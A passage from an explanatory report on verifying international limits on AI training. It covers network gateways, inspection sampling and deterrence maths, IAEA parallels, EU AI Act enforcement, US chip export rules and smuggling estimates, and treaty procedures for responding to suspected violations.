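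*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this idea to traffic entering and leaving a cluster. It proposes a gateway on every cable to the outside world, after the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. The gateway sends the verifier a hash of the contents, while the owner stores the contents themselves. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility and show that they came from declared work. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

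Glass splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so the owner can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. The gateway also removes ways for the owner to hide a message, by overwriting spare fields in the data's packaging with random numbers that both sides help generate and by releasing the data on a fixed schedule.

The gateway is meant to keep the owner from getting the results of secret computation out of the cluster. It cannot stop the computation itself. This could work well against the theft or covert training of a large model, but data could still leak through the model's answers, hidden in the small differences that a verifier has to tolerate when re-running them. In the paper's worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical answers every time would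 largely prevent this, and the paper cites DeepSeek's work as evidence that such software can run at scale.

An owner might also keep a secret model inside the cluster and send out only its conclusions, which could be very short. A gateway is unlikely to block all of them, so verifiers would still need sensors or taps near the chips.

The paper contains a design and simulations but no hardware test, so it gives no measured detection or false-alarm rates. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while one data-centre link may carry 100 gigabits. The researchers expect specialised hardware to close that gap, since others have already built devices that clean up traffic at such speeds.

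### Keeping connections slow

The "fixed set" rule described earlier allows small groups of chips only a slow connection to the outside, so inspectors would not have to recognise training. The rule relies on the difference in traffic between serving a model, which mostly involves sending out text, and training across many groups, which involves repeatedly sending updates for the whole model.

Suppose a group of 32 chips serves users, and each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. With about 200 bytes of packaging per token, as in the gateway paper, the group sends out roughly 100 megabits per second. Now suppose the owner wants many such groups to train a model with 100 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one full update is 200 gigabytes:

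(200 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (100 × 10^6 bits per second) = 16,000 seconds

Each exchange would take almost four and a half hours, while ordinary training makes one about every second. This calculation is simplified, and developers have found ways to compress updates and exchange them less often, so the limit mentioned earlier is much stricter, at about one megabit per second. At that speed, the group could barely send the text of its answers, with no packaging, images or video.

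Inspectors could check the cables and network switches, or supply the switches themselves, but they would have to make sure that the owner had not added other connections. The rule also would not prevent training within a group of chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 32 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In a month, they could perform 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far too little to create a frontier model but enough to modify an existing one.

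### Who is building the equipment, and what could be done meanwhile

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on this equipment as a small group. Amodo Design, whose pilot system for re-running declared work appeared in the previous section, provided the H200 for both studies with a current probe. It also offers researchers access to chips already fitted with sensors. Another project, TamperSec, is developing enclosures to protect AI hardware from physical tampering.

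Many of the parts are available. The current probe is a commercial product, and financial exchanges already use network taps to record trades. However, no one has tested a complete system on a large cluster. A planned follow-up to the data-centre simulation would measure training on several chips with an external meter, but the researchers do not yet have the equipment.

Governments that wanted to pause training before such systems were ready could switch the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty signed today would probably require this, with inspectors and satellites checking that sites stayed shut. Verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. He is not an expert and wrote the post partly with AI, but the experiments support his view that the tools are not ready.

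Power meters are much better at confirming a shutdown than at measuring how much computing took place. The chips should be disconnected, however, rather than left idle. Under Kimpson, Baker and Graham's formula, an operator could in the worst case secretly use up to about a quarter of the capacity of an A100 that is switched on but has no declared work. Inspectors would also need to check for generators and batteries, which could power the chips without drawing on the metered supply.

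A complete shutdown would cut off everyone who uses the site, including hospitals and businesses unrelated to frontier development. Governments would therefore be under pressure to reopen data centres before every check was reliable. Reopening in stages would be safer, beginning with small groups of chips on slow connections, because inspectors can enforce that limit without identifying which workloads are training. Faster connections could follow once sensors and gateways had withstood serious attempts to defeat them at the same scale.

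## How sure must states be before they rely on verification?

No combination of sensors, registers and inspectors will catch every violation, and according to Harack and colleagues no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified in 1988 about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. He said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's checks would "get the job done". Verification is good enough if each party can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating, and if the others would learn of a violation early enough to respond.

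### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it, compared with what it would have had by complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating does not pay when

pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L)

If the penalty for cheating (L) is four times the gain (G), any chance of detection above 20 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 91 per cent, and if the gain is a hundred times the penalty, 99 per cent. Governments can therefore make up for weak sensors with heavier penalties, but only while the penalties are large compared with the gain.

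According to an essay published by Lawfare, those in the AI race between the United States and China believe that whoever wins will "rule the world", though the essay calls the race misguided. A government that believes this will see any penalty as small next to G, so deterring it requires near-certain detection. A government that wrongly expects permanent dominance from one secret training run is just as hard to deter as one that is right.

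The other side will also demand more certainty when it has more to lose. Harack and colleagues point out that states took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they wanted to solve verification first. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

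Daley adds that the parties' interests differ in a winner-takes-all race. The state that is behind would welcome warning of its rival's next training run, but the leader would give away its advantage by providing it. He therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which each side declares its largest runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to stop. This should be easier to verify well enough, because a state that is allowed to train openly gains only surprise by training in secret.

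Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach a more hopeful result using game theory. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches and can respond. The faster the secret effort is likely to succeed, and the more power it would bring, the closer the monitoring has to be. But if monitoring revealed only whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect. Even under perfect monitoring, cheating would only return both states to where they would have been without a deal, and until then both would have saved the cost of an arms race.

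For AI, this result depends on whether the state that kept the deal could respond to cheating as well as if it had never signed. If it had shut its data centres and its researchers had found other work, it would restart behind the state that cheated. Keeping chips and staff ready would help, but a state that planned to cheat would also want them ready.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose a country has 40 declared data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit eight at random. Their chance of picking the violator is 8/40, or 20 per cent. If they draw a new random sample each time, the chance of picking it at least once in ten rounds is

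1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A single round would need to cover 36 of the 40 sites to do better. Inspectors could instead visit the sites in rotation and see all 40 in five rounds, but then the owner of a site they had just left would know they would not return until the next cycle.

The 89 per cent figure is correct only if inspectors always recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognised it only half the time, the figure would fall to 65 per cent. The violation must also last through all ten rounds. If the rounds are a month apart, a 90-day training run overlaps with only three of them, and the chance of catching it is 49 per cent. Inspectors also choose only from the 40 declared data centres, so they would never select an undeclared one.

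Nuclear inspectors plan with probabilities of this kind. The IAEA safeguards glossary gives the example of checking fresh reactor fuel with a 50 per cent chance of detecting gross defects.

Harack and colleagues ask how worried a Verifier should be if flawless checks cover 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware, and say there is no short answer. Much depends on how much computation the rule allows. If the country has a million H100s, the unchecked 200,000 could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, which is about 60 times a cap of 10^25 FLOP but below a cap of 10^27.

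### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose a remote test detects 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. If inspectors apply it to 200 sites, one of which is a violator, they can expect 0.95 true alarms and 199 × 0.05, or about ten, false ones. Although the test sounds accurate, only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

A second test of the same quality, applied only to the flagged sites, would leave between one and two alarms on average, and about 64 per cent of those alarms would be real. But the two tests together would catch the violator only 90 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the tests fail for different reasons. Two power sensors, for example, might both wrongly flag the same climate simulation as AI training.

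False alarms can weaken deterrence as well as waste inspectors' time. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal is harder to sustain if a state may be punished even when it complies. If others wrongly punish a compliant state with probability f, the condition for deterrence becomes

p > (G + fL) / (G + L)

When L is four times G, a 5 per cent chance of wrongful punishment raises the required chance of detection from 20 to 24 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 60 per cent. If every alarm led to punishment, an honest state with 200 sites would almost certainly be punished in the first round, so it would have nothing left to lose by cheating. An alarm should therefore lead first to questions and then to a visit, and only a confirmed violation should lead to penalties.

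### Detecting a violation in time

The first condition assumes that a state caught cheating loses what it hoped to gain. If other states detect the cheating too late, the cheat keeps G and suffers only the penalty L, so the threat of detection deters cheating only when p > G / L. If G is larger than L, even certain detection would not be enough to deter it. Fast detection therefore matters most when the potential gain is largest.

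The IAEA's official objective is the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. In 1977 an advisory group suggested numbers for the quantity, the detection time, the chance of detection and the chance of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as planning guidelines, not requirements, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

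A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts if it had everything else ready. The table compares the IAEA's conversion times with the detection goals Cochran listed in 2005 for states where the agency had not yet ruled out undeclared activities.

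| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran was puzzled that the goal for metal was about three times the conversion time. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would first have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. Tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. The IAEA now sets its goals state by state, but Cochran's objection about diplomacy still applies to any treaty, because states need time for diplomacy in addition to the time needed for detection.

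For a compute cap, the equivalent of conversion time is the time a secret run needs to pass the cap. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 would take three days. Inspectors who visit monthly would usually discover the larger run only after it had finished. They would do better to look for missing chips, because a state probably needs many months to gather 100,000 of them and build a site. The IAEA likewise monitors nuclear material so that it can detect a diversion before anyone assembles a bomb.

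### How far nuclear methods transfer to software

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. She attributes the system's success to cross-checking. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with any other information it can get, such as news reports or information from other governments, so a state that lies has to make the lie consistent with all of these sources.

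She discusses three tools in detail:

- The IAEA's open-source database gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's consent.
- Voluntary reports by AI companies, on matters such as compute use and outside audits, get a medium rating because they depend on the companies' goodwill.
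- Confidential inventories of all the hardware in a data centre get a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand them.

These ratings measure how easy each tool is to introduce. Ranking the tools by strength of evidence would nearly reverse the order. A public database will miss a training run that nobody has written about. The hardware inventory comes closest to what the IAEA does with plutonium.

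Some nuclear verification methods have no good equivalent for AI. Enrichment plants shed tiny particles of uranium, and inspectors have wiped surfaces to collect them since 1995. Cochran quotes the nuclear expert Marvin Miller, who considered this a significant deterrent to secretly making bomb-grade uranium in a declared plant. A computing run leaves no such particles. Its heat dissipates and the owner can delete the files, so a verifier has to install recording equipment before the run starts. A thief can also copy a model's weights without limit, which is impossible with stolen plutonium.

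In other respects, the nuclear system is less exact than its reputation suggests. By Cochran's figures, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel could not account for about 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passed through them. He estimated that a state could take a bomb's worth from a large plant in about a month without the IAEA noticing. Compute accounting has the same weakness, since a secret run can go unnoticed within the uncertainty about how heavily the chips were used. Cochran and his colleagues also disputed the 8 kg figure, and wanted the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth. The amount of material a bomb needs is at least fixed by physics, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model.

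### Three inspections or seven

Governments can disagree about how much certainty they need, as they did in the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The two figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist.

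An invented example shows how much the difference might have mattered. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would have a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 68 per cent chance. Either number would be more than enough to deter cheating if L were four times G, which requires a 20 per cent chance, and far too few if G were ten times L, which requires 91 per cent. The choice between three and seven would have decided whether cheating was worth the risk only if G was between about 0.6 and 2.1 times L.

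The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five visits might not have saved the comprehensive ban. Still, debating what one side could gain from a secret test and how soon the other could respond would have been more useful than debating the number of visits. AI negotiators could ask the same two questions about a secret violation before they discuss how many data centres to inspect.

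A government's tolerance for doubt can also change with its politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest sometimes make arms control possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored treaty as a hedge, while those that expected deception may risk a treaty with intensive verification.

### What else inspectors would see

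AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as an unauthorised take-off from an airport. That may be right for known sites, but the inspectors would also learn a great deal unrelated to the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason why arms control is so rare. A deal needs at least enough monitoring, T_min, to make cheating unattractive. It can have at most T_max, the level beyond which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it had learned than keep the deal. Without satellites or spies good enough to do the job alone, an agreement is possible only if

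T_min ≤ T_max

This range narrows when states believe that a lead in AI would be decisive. T_min rises because a cheater would gain more, and T_max probably falls because the secrets in a data centre would be worth more to a rival.

The INF talks show that the range can be widened. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology and factories. Negotiators settled on access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that detected banned missiles as they left but revealed no technical details of the others. They signed knowing that some violations might go undetected.

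In the most disturbing case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That is hard to be sure of, because Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam.

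A state can have as much reason to hide weakness as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. A state that exaggerated its progress in AI would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

A register of AI chips could also serve as a list of targets for missiles or cyberattacks. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist giving a rival the location of every chip they depend on. Daley warns that AI tools will help inspectors find violations and also infer secrets from the same data, so better detection may make the monitored state less willing to share anything.

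### Preventing abuse

Such fears have precedent. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Even a neutral monitor may not calm these fears, since a government may suspect it of bias or expect a rival to infiltrate it.

Harack and colleagues would leave most of the checking to software in a jointly monitored data centre on neutral ground, where both sides could read the code beforehand. People would step in mainly when the software found something wrong or the Verifier disputed a result. A computer's memory can be wiped but an assessor's cannot, so the assessors would need strict controls:

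- They would see only material that the Prover had agreed to show them.
- They would send out one bit per judgement, meaning a yes or a no, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from far away.
- Afterwards, they might be barred for some years from working for any government or leading AI company.

In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei provide milder precedents by letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

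Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one possibility among a million (2^20 is 1,048,576), which would be enough to work out a model's size quite precisely. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them. Daley similarly wants a joint secretariat to receive only narrowly specified records, and the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach.

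Harack and colleagues suggest equipment that monitors chips strictly without revealing exactly where they are. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors see less by accident. Similarly, under the nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise because Iran might have refused a deal that opened the bases, and because imperfect monitoring may be enough. An AI treaty could exempt military sites on the same grounds, provided the chip count showed that those sites together held too few chips for a forbidden run.

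## How far can one country's rules reach into another?

Inspectors can enter a foreign data centre only if the host government agrees. A state without a treaty can still put pressure on developers abroad, because it decides who may sell in its market and who may buy what its companies make. The European Union relies mainly on access to its market, and the United States on its control of AI chips.

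### Selling in Europe

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A provider based outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's technical documents and deals with the authorities. Providers of the most capable models (by default, those that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train) also have to test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

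Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties:

- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- If these don't settle the matter, or if it suspects a serious risk to the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The provider has to give them access, which can include source code (Article 92).
- It can tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
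- It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Article 101). Refusing access or supplying misleading information is enough to risk a fine.

For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the largest possible fine is 600 million. Losing the EU market could cost it much more. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, it would lose four billion euros in revenue a year by withdrawing. But the size of that loss also limits the Commission's power, since a company that expected to lose more by complying than by withdrawing would do better to leave.

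The Commission has had little time to use these powers. No fine under Article 101 is known as of early December 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Requests for information need not be public, so the Commission may be doing more than is publicly known. Its best-known step came earlier, in July 2025, when it published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

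### Where the EU's reach ends

A company can avoid the Act by not offering a model in Europe. Meta had already shown how this might work in 2024, when its licence for the Llama 3.2 models gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that could process images. Meta's complaint at the time was mainly about European data protection rules.

A fine is also hard to collect from a company with nothing in Europe to seize. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, 30.5 million euros. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. A frontier developer with European customers and offices would find a fine much harder to ignore, but a small company that modified an open model might be in Clearview's position.

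The Act's most serious gap is its exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. A laboratory in California or Hangzhou could train a dangerous model and use it only for its own research without ever having to give the Commission any documents. If thieves then stole the weights, or the developer lost control of the model, it could harm Europeans even though it had never been sold to them.

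### Supplying the chips

Chip controls can affect a developer much earlier, since it needs the chips for training. They can also affect a company that sells nothing in the United States. American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country, so a foreign company that resells it illegally is liable too. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the US government can fine such a company on its own authority, but it may need another state to extradite a foreign suspect before it can put them on trial.

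The United States first imposed sweeping limits on advanced chips for China in October 2022. It tightened them a year later, partly to stop Nvidia from designing chips that fell just below the limits. The licence requirement also depends on the buyer's nationality. Guidance issued in May confirmed that a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs a licence even for chips going to a data centre outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

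This still seemed to leave Chinese companies free to rent computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there began serving customers in China. US officials had previously advised that export law did not cover providing computing power, because it was a service and nothing was shipped to the user.

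### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

The United States has now restricted this kind of rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case.

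The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the government may still revise it. Data centres that already served such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until about 17 February, to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold corresponds to

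12,000,000 / (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s

TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could therefore modify existing models and serve many users but not train a frontier model at one site in a reasonable time.

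It might try to rent from several sites instead. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to share work as a single system. This covers an operator who splits one large site into ten small ones. The rule would be harder to apply to ten unrelated operators who each saw only a small part of a training run.

Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The rule also covers indirect customers, such as a Japanese company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The United States can thus obtain information about computing in other countries without a treaty, by making it a condition of supply. But other governments get no right to see that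 information, and the rule does not limit what American developers may train.

It also adds licence requirements for particular countries, whoever the data centre's customers are.

| Where the chips are going | When the supplier needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Any country | The data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries | Systems that only recommend products or content, if the supplier reports them |
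| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Always | Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company, if the supplier reports the shipments |
| United Arab Emirates | Always | Transactions that involve only preapproved companies |

The five countries in the second row were officially chosen because the risk of chips being diverted is higher than normal. As a result, a Malaysian company needs permission from Washington to buy chips for its own data centre, while an American competitor nearby does not. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects trouble for telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Those that rent from an American cloud company will notice less difference.

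The US government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under its export rules. Malaysia's second finance minister has said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. One bank estimated that, in its worst case, the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Singapore's position is more careful. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will help American officials check companies there and act against businesses that use Singapore to evade the controls.

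American courts could still weaken the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the same agency had supported and which would have given it power over remote access. The agency now treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" that needs a licence, even if nobody moves the chips. It also claims that some of this remote rental has been illegal since 2023, which must have surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice.

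### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for the 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier examples, if they were H100s and one company had all of them.

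Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips end up. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Singapore's prime minister says that most of these chips never enter the country, because sellers record the sale in Singapore and ship directly to the buyer's real location. The gap therefore does not measure smuggling.

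Individual cases are more informative. US prosecutors have charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in the dummy-server case. In November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business was lawful. American officials had taken part in a check at the company 17 months earlier, in June 2025, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. By the time of the blacklisting, any diverted chips could have been used to complete several large training runs.

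Avellar and Grunewald say the US agency responsible has a small budget and outdated technology, and they think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for 2027 would still not be enough. Sellers such as Nvidia are not responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless they know of a planned diversion or ignore warning signs, so the government often has to pursue small foreign companies instead.

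Licensed sales may now matter more than smuggling. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The new conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), limit a company's shipments of a chip to China to half of what it ships to American customers. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is 1,200 times the number a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. If all of them were delivered and were as fast as an H100, together they could perform about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than the highest of the proposed treaty caps.

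### Do the chip controls work?

The answer depends on what the controls are supposed to achieve. They have made advanced computing more expensive and less convenient for China, but they have not cut China off from it, and the approved sales suggest that Washington is no longer trying to. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies would also have had less reason to rent so much computing power abroad if they could have bought the chips freely.

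Chinese experts quoted in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, say the new rule will not stop China's progress. They have an obvious reason to say so, but the controls do give Chinese companies a stronger incentive to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which American law cannot control as easily. No one can observe how capable Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, so estimates of the controls' effect will remain uncertain.

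The new rule on rented computing has a disadvantage as a safety measure, because if it pushes some customers to smuggle chips instead, the United States will know less about what they are doing. Officials may be able to inspect a rented chip in the country where it is kept, and its owner can cut off the customer. Neither is possible with a smuggled chip in China. It is unclear whether many customers will switch, since smuggling is riskier and they can now buy some chips legally.

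The rule may also hurt diplomacy with China. The United States announced it a few days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction", and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing will be harder to persuade to declare its chips to a verifier if it expects Washington to use the information to find the next supplier to cut off.

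### Pax Silica

The United States cannot control the chip supply alone, because many of the key suppliers are abroad. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative that brings together governments that want to secure the supplies needed for AI. Ten of these governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Anews lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

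The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task. According to The National, the declaration covers technology that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage if it were stolen or transferred to them. It also calls for less dependence on single suppliers, and the signatories will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. None of the reported commitments limits what a member may develop, and the accounts mention no inspections or penalties. The group includes several important suppliers, so it could become useful for tracking chips, but it has not yet agreed on how to make frontier AI safer.

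Membership has not protected governments from American controls either. The rule on foreign data centres, issued on the day of the signing, imposed new licence requirements on chips for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Under the same rule, many Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the status that would let factories make their advanced chips without a licence.

The ten signatories did not include the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden or the European Commission, which were expected to sign a week later. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is also missing, as are Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the other four countries that the United States considers a high diversion risk. No African or Latin American government signed. Governments outside the group have no part in writing its rules but may have to follow them to obtain chips.

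### Models that anyone can download

The EU's power over its market and American power over chips both weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy them, share them and run them in a country whose government does not object. The Commission could fine the developer and order it to stop distributing the model, but a recall would not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Similarly, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 could forbid Europeans to use the model but could not stop them from getting a copy.

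Chip controls do little to stop people from using such a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each have 1.28 terabytes, which is enough to hold it. A foreign data centre could run 46 copies for Chinese customers on 736 chips, below the threshold of 750.

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights in the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It covered only the most compute-intensive models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule removed it.

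The lag between the release of a leading closed model and that of an equally capable open one shows roughly how long restrictions on closed models can keep an ability from becoming widely available. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated this lag at five to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months, using an index of many tests. The second figure is more than a year old, and the lag may have changed. It may also understate the lag, because a developer can train an open model to do well on well-known tests without making it equally good at other work. Even a lag of a year would leave governments little time to prepare for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

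A government that wants to prevent this has to act before the weights are public. The EU can require a developer to assess the risks of a very capable open model before releasing it in Europe, since the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk. But many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies that could publish them without seeking European customers, so the Chinese government will often be best placed to stop a dangerous release.

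## What can be done when a party cheats or a state stays out?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors find that 10,000 registered H100s have gone missing from a data centre. Satellite images show new cooling towers on a warehouse in the same country. The government replies that thieves took the chips and that the warehouse stores frozen food. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the missing chips could exceed the treaty's limit in three days. The other parties must decide whether this is a violation, and then respond before someone finishes the model and copies it.

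### From a finding to a response

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a timetable for these decisions. This is the MIRI draft treaty with the cap of 10^24 FLOP, and it would handle the missing chips as follows:

1. A state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
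2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can order a challenge inspection. The accused state then has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused have to approve the inspectors.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes.

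These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but too long for the warehouse case. If the complaint went through every stage, inspectors would arrive on about the sixth day at the earliest, and the draft gives the Council no deadline for its decisions. A state with strong evidence could save time by requesting an inspection straight away.

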